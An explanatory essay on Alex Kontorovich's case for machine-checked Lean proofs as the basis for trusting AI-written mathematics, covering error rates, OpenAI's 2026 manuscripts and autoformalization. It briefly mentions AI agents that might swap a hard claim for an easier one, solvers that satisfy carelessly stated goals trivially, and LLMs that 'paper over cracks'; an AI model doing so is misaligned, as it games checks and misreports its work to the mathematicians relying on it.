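# Alex Kontorovich on machine-checked proofs as the basis for trusting AI mathematics

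## Why Kontorovich will not rely on an AI that is right 99% of the time

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, argues that mathematicians cannot build on AI-written proofs, however rarely the AI is wrong, unless software has checked every step and a person has confirmed that the checked statement means what its author intended. He made this argument in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), shortly after several AI systems had reportedly earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Thirteen months later, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on research problems in a single day. Anyone who wants to use those results must now make a choice that Kontorovich had posed as a thought experiment.

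Kontorovich's view owes much to his field, analytic number theory, which uses the tools of calculus to study whole numbers, above all the primes. Its proofs can run to dozens of pages. They combine many small theorems (lemmas), each of which holds only when certain parameters are within certain ranges, and those ranges must all be compatible in the end. One wrong minus sign can invalidate the main result. When such a proof contains messy algebra, Kontorovich can give it to a program such as Mathematica and never go over it again. He wanted a program that would do the same for the logic of a whole paper, and around 2020 he took up Lean, which checks proofs.

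He now organises the "Prime Number Theorem and More" project (PNT+) with Terence Tao, which rewrites results of analytic number theory in Lean's language. The prime number theorem describes how primes grow rarer among larger numbers. At a 2025 workshop that Kontorovich helped to lead, participants finished the remaining steps of its proof in five eight-hour days, and he completed the last one, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. He also sits on the strategic advisory board of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and declares this interest in his essay.

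### What a language model does and what Lean does

Kontorovich describes a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, as a function. It takes text, split into words and punctuation marks (tokens), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. For a sentence from a Harry Potter novel that breaks off after "how to", he imagines 20% for "destroy", 7% for "find" and 0.003% for "sandwich". A chatbot picks one token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until it picks the token that means stop. Newer systems also use tools and reread their own drafts, but nothing in the basic loop checks whether a sentence is true.

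A proof assistant is software that makes exactly that test. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks each step down to the axioms. Lean is the proof assistant Kontorovich uses, and the one most used for AI mathematics. Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and proved theorems, about two million lines long when he wrote, and it spares users from starting at the axioms each time. His essay includes this complete theorem:

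```
import Mathlib

theorem sqrt2_irrational : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by
  exact irrational_sqrt_two
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The formal statement, that the square root of 2 is irrational, is between the colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `:=` and only cites a theorem already in Mathlib. Kontorovich also shows a version that follows a standard textbook argument step by step. It takes 140 lines because Lean requires proof of steps a textbook skips, such as the fact that any fraction can be written so that its numerator and denominator are not both even.

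The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks each finished proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that other programs can recheck a proof once a user exports it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof, so its result isn't random even when the steps come from a random process. Someone still has to read the formal statement, and a kernel can have bugs, but neither problem gets worse because a machine found the proof.

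### Errors along one long proof

Kontorovich gives two arguments, of unequal strength, against trusting AI proofs that nobody has checked. One is that a long proof has more places to go wrong. Unlike a badly chosen word in a poem, he observes, a single false step can invalidate everything that follows it in a proof. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the probability of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

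The chance that a whole proof is right depends heavily on p, the chance that each step is right. At 99.99% per step, a figure Kontorovich uses in his conclusion, a proof of 1,000 steps is right about 90% of the time and a proof of 10,000 steps about 37%. These figures support his remark that even such a model would be unreliable over thousands of steps. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold allows a proof roughly a hundred times as long with the same chance of being right. To get 10,000 steps right 99% of the time, a model could make only about one error per million steps.

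Independence is a harder assumption to defend. If a model errs on 1% of steps but then rereads its draft and fixes 99% of the errors, its error rate falls to 0.01%, and its chance of finishing the 1,000-step proof without an error rises from 0.004% to 90%. Further rereading may help less, since a model can overlook the same mistake each time. Mistakes also cluster. A model that has misread a definition will go wrong wherever the definition appears and perhaps nowhere else, so more proofs are free of errors than the formula predicts. And some false steps do no lasting damage because they can be replaced with correct ones.

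So 0.004% illustrates how errors multiply, but it is a poor estimate of what any real system achieves. Kontorovich acknowledges this when he writes that the conflict between a random process and an exact subject may "simply dissolve" as models improve. They have improved faster than he expected. He thought the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in his field, would remain formidable even for sophisticated AI. Fourteen months later, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported its proof in 17 million lines of Lean.

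If Lean rejects every wrong step immediately and the model tries again, a model that is right 99% of the time needs about 1.01 attempts per step, or some 1,010 attempts for the 1,000-step proof. Without Lean, and with independent errors, the same model would have to write around 23,000 complete proofs on average to produce one without a mistake, and nobody would know which one was correct.

### A hundred papers a day

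Kontorovich's other argument, the better of the two, is that he would not know which results were wrong. He imagines an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are entirely correct. The hundredth has a subtle fault, such as a case the proof does not cover or a missing minus sign. He would not rely on this system, because he would have to read all 100 papers to find out which 99 he could use, and checking a research paper may be little easier than writing one. He would spend most of his time confirming correct work and might still miss the fault.

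Kontorovich would "use enthusiastically" an AI that produced only ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, provided he had learned to read the formal statements. The AI that is right 99% of the time would give him some 36,000 correct papers a year, but he prefers the ten because he can build on them at once.

This argument requires only that some papers are wrong and that the reader cannot tell which, so it holds whether or not the errors are independent. Independence matters once results build on one another. Suppose a new theorem cites 50 of the machine's papers and nobody has checked them. If errors occur independently, the probability that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the 50 come from a single day's batch of 100 with exactly one bad paper, the probability is 50%. If errors cluster so that the 50 papers are either all correct or all wrong, it is 99%. The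 theorem's author cannot know which of these figures is closest to the truth.

Kontorovich accepts that human mathematics has errors too, but he argues that readers have learned where to be suspicious of human papers. They look at the quality of the exposition and at how the author handles awkward special cases, and they ask whether the claim is plausible given what they already know. These signals also let experts recognise a brilliant proof by someone they have never heard of, and he cites Yitang Zhang's work on gaps between primes as an example. An AI that is right 99% of the time may well be more accurate than the published literature, but if it produces a hundred papers a day that all look alike, readers can't tell which ones to doubt.

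Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, wrote to Kontorovich that LLMs "would be very happy to paper over any or all cracks" in an argument. Buzzard feels less inclined to read a paper properly when it comes from an LLM, which produces plausible text, than when it comes from a human author who believes the text is true.

The reply is strong, but it overstates how reliable the human signals are. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous in the twentieth century, published or claimed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture that turned out to contain subtle errors. Mathematicians also can't check everything, so they often rely on people they know and journals they trust rather than on the text, a situation the Simons Foundation describes as a "trust bottleneck". An AI system could in principle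 earn a similar reputation, and if it honestly marked its doubtful lemmas, readers would regain some clues about where errors might be. But confident, well-organised exposition used to be hard to produce without understanding the mathematics. Now that it is easy, readers can no longer treat it as evidence of understanding, whatever the error rate.

### Does any error rate make the tool unusable?

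Kontorovich goes further and writes that "a non-zero error rate creates an unusable tool", even at 99.999%. This claim is too strong. If each paper had a 99.99% chance of being correct, the 50 independent papers behind the theorem would all be correct 99.5% of the time, and many mathematicians would accept those odds for a working assumption. They could also state the new theorem conditionally, as they have long done with results that assume the Riemann hypothesis.

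Some AI results can be checked directly, without trusting the AI. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant, computed from a map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5 and that fits in one social-media post. The map acts on three-dimensional space and its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

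A reader can check this by differentiating three polynomials, computing one determinant, seeing that every variable cancels, and then substituting the colliding points. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether Fable 5 is right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The rest of the claim doesn't require trust either, because adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open.

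Kontorovich grants that unchecked papers are worth searching for ideas. For example, in 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. About a week later, human mathematicians used its techniques to settle the separate sum-product problem, also in the negative. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) records Kontorovich telling this story in a discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. He also said there that an AI with a 1% hit rate on 1,000 problems would produce ten good papers a year, which would be a "fantastic" career in mathematics.

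A tool that fails 99 times in 100 can evidently be useful to him if somebody can pick out the successes. His claim about error rates applies to long proofs that take a lot of work to check and whose results a reader wants to cite as fact. Most of what a research mathematician does with other people's theorems involves such proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced a broad set of new results from an unreleased model, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. At the rate Kontorovich had imagined, the manuscripts amount to about a week's work. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000, which is little compared with the expert time needed to referee a research paper. Few of the results offer the shortcut that the Jacobian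 counterexample did, since only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples of any kind and most of the rest prove general statements.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, although the code does not always cover a paper's main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

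OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two dependent papers used. None of the three had Lean code. Kontorovich had warned of exactly this kind of error and feared it would spread this way, from one unchecked paper to others that relied on it.

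The release is at most 99.6% correct, because at least three of its 722 manuscripts failed. Those three include only errors that somebody found and that OpenAI could not repair. By October 10, Leech and colleagues knew of 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. If each was in a separate manuscript, 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%, had known faults. In Kontorovich's thought experiment, repairable faults count too, because a reader who cites the paper does not know about them.

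Papers without Lean code make up more than half of the release, and their errors will be found only if a competent person reads them closely. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite the manuscripts, because they can be difficult to understand and can lack citations. In mid-November, Xena still listed only three retractions. That is some evidence that fatal errors are uncommon, but it could also mean that few people have read the papers carefully.

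*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes downloading all of OpenAI's formal proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. No outsider could do that for the papers without Lean code. The release also weakens the trade-off Kontorovich had proposed, which was to settle for ten papers a year in return for certainty, because OpenAI supplied around 300 papers with at least some formal code in one day.

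### Correct and interesting

Kontorovich, who once edited a special issue of the journal *Experimental Mathematics* on proof assistants, told the Simons Foundation that a journal has to decide separately whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean helps only with correctness, so it will certify an uninteresting result such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

At the congress in Philadelphia, in a discussion recorded by Quanta Magazine, he said more bluntly that theorems have no intrinsic value. Mathematicians value them, he said, and AI companies value them for now because they make good marketing. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. He thinks hardly anything depends on whether it is true. The theorem matters because the attempt to prove it led mathematicians to discover number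 systems in which factorization into primes is not unique, and later to some of the deepest results in modern number theory.

Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs in the October release cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A Lean certificate could show that those results are true, but not that they are important.

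## Getting a written proof into Lean

The ten verified papers a year that Kontorovich would use can exist only if someone can write their theorems in Lean. In September 2025, he could not even state most of the theorems that interested him, because Mathlib lacked the definitions. To state a theorem about an object missing from the library, a user must define the object and everything its definition depends on that the library also lacks.

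He writes that new mathematics grows exponentially at some rate δ, that formal libraries grow at some rate ε, and that, "as far as I can tell", δ > ε. He gives no measurement of either rate. If he was right, the share of mathematics available in Lean was shrinking, in proportion to e^(−(δ−ε)t) after t years. Even if libraries grew faster than mathematics, catching up could take decades. A library that holds 1% of mathematics and grows ten percentage points a year faster than mathematics itself would need ln(100)/0.10 years, or about 46.

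His proposal therefore depends on autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural-language mathematics into formal statements and proofs. Autoformalization requires less of an AI than research does, because the proofs already exist. Kontorovich jokes that he went from wanting to do research, to wanting enough formalization to do research, to wanting enough AI to do enough formalization.

### Quasi-autoformalization

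Kontorovich calls his design "quasi-autoformalization" because a human may step in wherever that saves time. It has four roles, each of which an AI system can fill.

The Decomposer splits a proof from a paper or textbook into small, explicit steps. How small the steps must be depends on what Mathlib already contains and how capable the Solver is. If a step is too big, the Solver gets stuck on it, and the Decomposer has to divide it again.

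The Translator writes each step as a formal statement and puts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. Lean accepts the resulting scaffold with a warning, although it proves nothing yet. If the Translator writes malformed code, Lean reports an error at once. A well-formed statement with the wrong meaning is more dangerous because it triggers no error. If the statement is false, the Solver fails to prove it or even disproves it, as AlphaProof did with many that Kontorovich had written himself. If it is true, the mistake can pass through every stage unnoticed.

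The Solver tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. This is the safest job to give to an unreliable model, because Lean rejects invalid proofs and any failure leaves a visible `sorry`.

The Conductor decides how to handle failures. It can request smaller steps or a new translation, search Mathlib for the missing result, or call a human. A bad Conductor can't get a false proof past Lean, but it can waste a lot of computing time, for example by having the Solver try again to prove a false statement.

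### From Rudin's paragraph to one line

Kontorovich demonstrates the process on the proof in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook that √2 is irrational. Rudin supposes that √2 = m/n for integers m and n that are not both even. Then m² = 2n², so m² is even and hence m is even. That makes m² divisible by 4, so n² is even and n is even too, which contradicts the choice of m and n.

Claude, acting as Decomposer, turned this short paragraph into eleven lemmas. One of them is that an integer with an even square is itself even. Claude then translated the lemmas into a scaffold of about sixty lines, in which this one reads:

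```
have lemma5 : ∀ k : ℤ, Even (k^2) → Even k := by sorry
```

The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and ℤ stands for the integers. The scaffold also contains a step that Rudin had no reason to write, which converts m² = 2n² from an equation about real numbers into one about integers. The equation first appears in the real numbers because √2 is a real number, and Lean requires the conversion before anyone can apply facts about even integers to it.

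A Solver, with some help from Kontorovich, then filled in every `sorry`, which produced the 140-line proof mentioned earlier. This work was unnecessary, because a Conductor that searched Mathlib first could have found `irrational_sqrt_two` and written the one-line proof. The library gap affects research in the same way, since a result that takes one line if the library has it may take thousands if it doesn't.

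### Tests in 2025

In May 2025 Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as a Solver for unfinished parts of PNT+. One part required showing that the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), which analytic number theorists use to study the primes, satisfies |ζ(s)| ≥ 1 whenever s is close enough to 1 but not equal to it. This is immediate to a mathematician. Mathlib already had the theorem that (s − 1)ζ(s) tends to 1 as s approaches 1, so ζ(s) behaves like 1/(s − 1) near s = 1 and grows without bound.

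AlphaProof had trained only on olympiad problems, which never involve complex analysis, yet it found a proof that Lean accepted. Kontorovich calls the proof barely comprehensible even to an expert, but it uses a reasonable argument by contradiction. If there were points arbitrarily close to 1 with |ζ(s)| < 1, then (s − 1)ζ(s) would tend to 0 along them, but by Mathlib's theorem it tends to 1. AlphaProof also needlessly extracted a convergent subsequence from a sequence that already converges, and it named a variable `and`. Kontorovich didn't care what the code looked like. He knew the lemma was true and didn't plan to submit the proof to Mathlib, so he moved on to the next goal.

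At the June 2025 workshop, the participants who finished the Lean proof of the prime number theorem did the Solver's work themselves. The workshop brought together 57 postdocs, graduate students and early-career researchers, according to the Simons Foundation. PNT+ had a "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another, so a newcomer could take on one goal without mastering the rest. Before the workshop, volunteers, including software engineers with a few spare hours at weekends, had been making slow progress through these goals.

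A stronger form of the theorem also bounds the error in its estimate of the number of primes. In their September talk at MIT, *Gauss*, Lichtman and Han (2025) presented a Lean proof of this form. The proof completed a challenge that Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024. Both speakers work at Math, Inc., whose AI agent Gauss wrote most of the code. Math, Inc.'s *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) reports that the proof took three weeks and about 25,000 lines of code.

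The mathematician Jared Lichtman acted as Decomposer, while Gauss translated and solved. Math, Inc. also credits people with reviewing key lemmas and strategies. Gauss built on what PNT+ had already formalized, so starting from Mathlib alone would have taken longer than three weeks.

### The formalization factor

To predict when mathematicians will adopt Lean, Kontorovich proposes the formalization factor, which is the time needed to discover and formalize a result divided by the time needed to discover it and write it up in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system in mathematics. An older measure, the de Bruijn factor, divides the number of lines of formal code by the number of lines of ordinary proof, and estimates of 4 to 10 are common. He thinks line counts stopped being a good measure of human effort once LLMs could quickly write thousands of lines.

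In 2025 he put the formalization factor at "perhaps 10, perhaps 100", depending on the field and the mathematician's experience. He expects nearly everyone to switch once it falls below 1, just as mathematicians took up LaTeX around 1990, when typing their own papers became faster than writing them by hand. Getting there mainly requires a comprehensive library. He thought Mathlib could become large enough for many core areas within 5 to 10 years, if AI kept helping.

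Formalizing a finished paper can never bring the factor below 1, because the time spent on discovery counts in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a mathematician spends 500 hours finding and writing up a result, then 20 more supervising an AI that formalizes it. The factor is 520/500, or 1.04. It can fall below 1 only if working in Lean speeds up the research itself.

### Millions of lines in 2026

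Formalization became easier much faster than Kontorovich had forecast. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's model Sol to a complete formalization of the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Buzzard tells the story in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). The company Logical Intelligence had already formalized the argument in under a week, but it had assumed a deep theorem from number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Sol proved that theorem too, which required parts of global class field theory. Formalizing that theory had still seemed "like a fantasy" to Buzzard in 2025.

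Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks, about 80 times as fast as the Mathlib community, which took nine years to write 2.3 million. Buzzard calls some of Sol's code decent and some of it horrible.

In August a team of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the size as 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the theorem statements and their dependencies. They used the graph to choose what to prove next, which is much of the Conductor's job in Kontorovich's scheme.

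People did very little of the mathematics during the run beyond writing the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. They otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Separate agents usually checked that a statement was true before an agent tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. The agents drew on earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two other projects. Their main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), and the smaller cases rest on an earlier formalization by Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez.

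Individual mathematicians can now do something similar with ordinary subscriptions. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports formalizing a 145-page paper he wrote with Vlad Vicol in about 36 hours. His method resembles Kontorovich's design. One agent directs up to twelve others and builds a map of the proof. The agents write the most important statements in Lean and then freeze them, so that no agent can later replace a hard claim with an easier one. A cheap model writes most of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest.

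In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that he and a collaborator began in February and had two joint papers in Lean within a month. Around ten hours of classes had taught him enough Lean to check that the formal versions were right. He says that a differential equations paper of more than 100 pages typically divides into five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and a mistake in one can undo much of the work. He formalizes parts as "checkpoints" while the research is under way, which lets him take bigger risks with the rest. This could plausibly bring the formalization factor below 1, but he gives no timings.

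Kontorovich's forecast may still prove right about Mathlib, which has grown only modestly since he wrote, but it was too cautious about the effort needed to build missing foundations. He called building them oneself "prohibitively expensive". A few AI agents can now do it in days, in a separate collection of code for each project, so mathematicians no longer need to wait for Mathlib to include them. Whether ε now exceeds δ depends on whether those collections count as part of the library.

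### Does the quality of the code matter?

The Lean version of Armstrong's paper is 270,000 lines long, or about 1,900 lines per page of the paper. If a printed page has 40 lines, that is more than 45 lines of code for each line of text, far above the usual de Bruijn factor of 4 to 10. Some of the excess is background that the paper assumes. But AI-written code is also often verbose, and in October 2026 seven leading Lean users warned about what happens when such code accumulates.

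In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI and want nearly all of mathematics formalized eventually, but they fear that rushing will do "lasting damage". Their main example is the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, which concerns the densest arrangement of equal balls in higher dimensions. A group of mathematicians was already working on the 8-dimensional case when Math, Inc. completed it with Gauss in February 2026. Hariharan, a member of that group, told Scientific American that the company had shared some results in autumn 2025 and then stopped communicating. Math, Inc. (2026) reports that Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case from the original paper in two weeks, and the code grew from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines. The original group tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth,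 and went back to writing its own version, with plenty of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either. They argue that nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so a formalization is valuable only for what people can do with it afterwards. Buzzard had sounded more positive in September, when he told Anthropic that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon". The two remarks are compatible if he meant that the later parts of the proof build successfully on the earlier ones. Other mathematicians would find the code hard to build on. According to Xena, it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and Lean can be slow with it even on a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in it, against 8,312 in Mathlib.

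This falls well short of what Kontorovich had asked for. He wanted AI to write polished, maintainable code that fits into the existing library, and he considered Lean unusable for research if it took more than a few seconds to respond to a new line. He could still accept AlphaProof's ugly lemma because he only needed to know that Lean had checked it. Lean's check is also enough for anyone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. Avigad and colleagues grant this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They say the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

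They go further than Kontorovich and say that a lousy formalization of a known result is worse than none, because it could discourage people from doing the job properly and a grand failure would be hard to recover from. The cases they cite don't show this happening, since the sphere-packing group and Buzzard both carried on with their own versions. But both projects were well under way, and Buzzard had a five-year grant. The risk is greater for theorems that nobody has started on, because a funder may see no reason to pay for a second formalization.

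Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, draws the opposite conclusion from the Fermat proof: autoformalization works at scale, so it is time to build a formal library of all known mathematics. The company Axiom Math has since tried to do this for algebraic geometry. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced 16 million lines covering a 7,500-page reference work on the subject, and presents them as a single reusable library. Its usefulness as a library will depend on whether other people's proofs import it. PNT+ has already been reused in this way on a small scale. A Lean package listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, formalizes a simpler version of the unit distance counterexample and takes the prime number theorem from PNT+ as its only input from analysis.

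AI can also help write libraries that people want to use. Taylor describes how David Muñoz-Lahoz, a specialist in Banach lattices (a topic in analysis), used it to build a library for his field. He had the core theory in place within two months and then began teaching colleagues to contribute. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October, recommends this kind of arrangement, in which subject experts guide the construction and upkeep of reusable libraries.

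## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but Lean does not check whether that statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind. A statement that differs in meaning from the intended theorem is a misformalization, and Lean will still accept a correct proof of it. Kontorovich finds that formally stating exactly what he means is sometimes as hard as proving it.

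### An Archimedean property with an empty proof

The Archimedean property of the real numbers is that however small a positive number ε may be, some natural number N is large enough to make 1/N smaller still. Kontorovich gives this version, which Lean accepts:

```
theorem ArchimedeanProperty : ∀ (ε : ℝ), ε > 0 → ∃ (N : ℕ), 1 / N < ε := by
  intro ε hε
  use 0
  simp_all
```

The statement looks like a word-for-word translation: for every real number ε, if ε is positive, then there exists a natural number N with 1/N < ε. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and a function in Lean must have a value for every input, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. Mathlib gives 1/0 the arbitrary value 0, which Lean users call a junk value.

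The proof takes any ε, records the assumption that ε > 0 under the name `hε`, and chooses N = 0. It then has to show that 1/0 < ε. Since 1/0 is 0, this is just the assumption that ε is positive, and the proof never uses a large number.

Junk values save a lot of work elsewhere. With this convention, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c is true even when c is 0, so nobody has to prove that c isn't 0 before using the rule. Rules that need a non-zero denominator, such as (a/b) × b = a, include that condition as a hypothesis.

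The flaw in `ArchimedeanProperty` appears when someone tries to use it to prove that 1/n tends to 0. That proof needs, for each ε > 0, a number N such that 1/n < ε for every n ≥ N. The theorem gives some N with 1/N < ε, and the natural next step is that 1/n ≤ 1/N whenever n ≥ N. But the theorem allows N = 0, and 1/0 is 0 in Lean, while 1/n is 1 when n = 1. The step is therefore false, and Lean rejects it. Requiring N > 0 in the original statement fixes this, because proving the theorem then requires a sufficiently large N.

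### The zeta function at s = 1

The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except s = 1, where it grows without bound. The Riemann hypothesis is that ζ(s) = 0 only at the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points with real part 1/2.

Lean's version of ζ needs a value at s = 1 too. *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the "somewhat embarrassing episode" that followed. Loeffler had announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that amounted to the claim that every zero of ζ, other than the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that the junk value at s = 1 might be 0. In that case, 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would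 be trivially false.

Nobody knew the value because nobody had chosen it. Mathlib first defines a function Λ₀(s) by an integral that causes no trouble anywhere. It then sets

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

and finally multiplies Λ(s) by π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2) to get ζ(s), with a correction at s = 0. At s = 1 the last term of Λ is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so Λ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. The multiplier equals 1 there. After a delicate calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that Mathlib's ζ(1) is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. That is about −0.98, so the original statement was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis after all, by luck.

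Kontorovich suggests that if the value of ζ(1) had been 0, an AI might have announced a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis in a petabyte of incomprehensible code whose only real content was that ζ(1) = 0. Mathlib's present definition of the hypothesis rules this out. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* quotes the definition's conditions.

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if it is a zero of the function (`riemannZeta s = 0`), is not a trivial zero (`¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`), and is not 1 (`s ≠ 1`). The symbols ¬∃ mean "there is no". Since n starts at 0, the condition on trivial zeros excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. Loeffler and Stoll have proved ζ(1) ≠ 0, so the condition `s ≠ 1` is logically unnecessary, but it lets a reader accept the statement without knowing about their calculation. Gomes and Kontorovich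 avoided the problem in their earlier formal statement by considering only numbers with real part strictly between 0 and 1.

A reader also has to trust `riemannZeta`, but doesn't have to retrace how Mathlib builds it. Only one function agrees with the series where the real part exceeds 1 and has a complex derivative everywhere except at s = 1. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties, so only its junk value at s = 1 is arbitrary, and the definition of the Riemann hypothesis excludes that point.

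Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of November 2026 proves the statement given by this definition. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) could therefore certify the result by relying on a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. A mathematician needs to understand one line and one function to know what the 17 million lines prove.

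### What each check can catch

Reading the statement and every definition it uses can in principle expose any misformalization. In practice, people see what they expect, and `ArchimedeanProperty` looks correct to anyone who has forgotten that N can be 0. Reading also takes longer when a definition depends on many others.

Testing simple cases can expose mistakes that are hard to spot by reading. If a definition of "prime" includes 1, an attempt to prove that 1 is not prime will fail. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, mostly research problems and known theorems, that includes 2,144 such tests. These tests catch only mistakes that affect the cases somebody thought to test.

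Searching for a proof of the negation catches statements that have become false. When Kontorovich tried AlphaProof on PNT+, the system disproved "embarrassingly many" of the intermediate claims he had written. He could usually see quickly which assumption he had left out, and then he corrected the claim and ran the search again. This check would never have flagged `ArchimedeanProperty`, which is true but far too weak. In that case, the warning sign is a suspiciously easy proof.

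Google DeepMind had built the search for negations into AlphaProof for a different reason. Many olympiad problems require an answer, such as the set of all integers with some property. A careless formal version requires only a proof that there is a set S equal to {n | n has the property}. The solver can take S to be that same set, and Lean will accept the proof because every set equals itself. A useful formal statement has to contain a specific answer, such as S = {1, 2, 4}. AlphaProof therefore got about 100 candidate answers from an LLM, quickly disproved around 98 of them, and concentrated on the rest.

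*Formal Conjectures* handles such questions with a placeholder that the solver must replace with a specific value. This separates finding the answer from proving it. But if a question asks for the smallest n with property P, Lean would still accept "the smallest n with property P" as the value, so a person has to decide whether the value counts as an answer.

Using a theorem in later proofs catches statements that are too weak, as happened in the attempt to prove that 1/n tends to 0. This check works even when everyone has misread the statement. But it happens only if somebody wants to use the theorem, which may be years after it is announced.

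### Faulty statements among the Erdős problems

*Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection, although people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every submission. Some of these errors came from the sources. Paul Erdős's problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed extra conditions. For instance, the answer is trivially no if some such power divides every value of f.

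Sloppy informal statements are a real problem, but people or AI systems introduced at least 83% of the errors while translating accurate, explicit statements into Lean.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problems then in *Formal Conjectures*. The system combines an LLM with AlphaProof and repeatedly revises a Lean proof using Lean's error messages. It solved nine problems (2.5%), at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts checked that the formal statement expressed the original problem.

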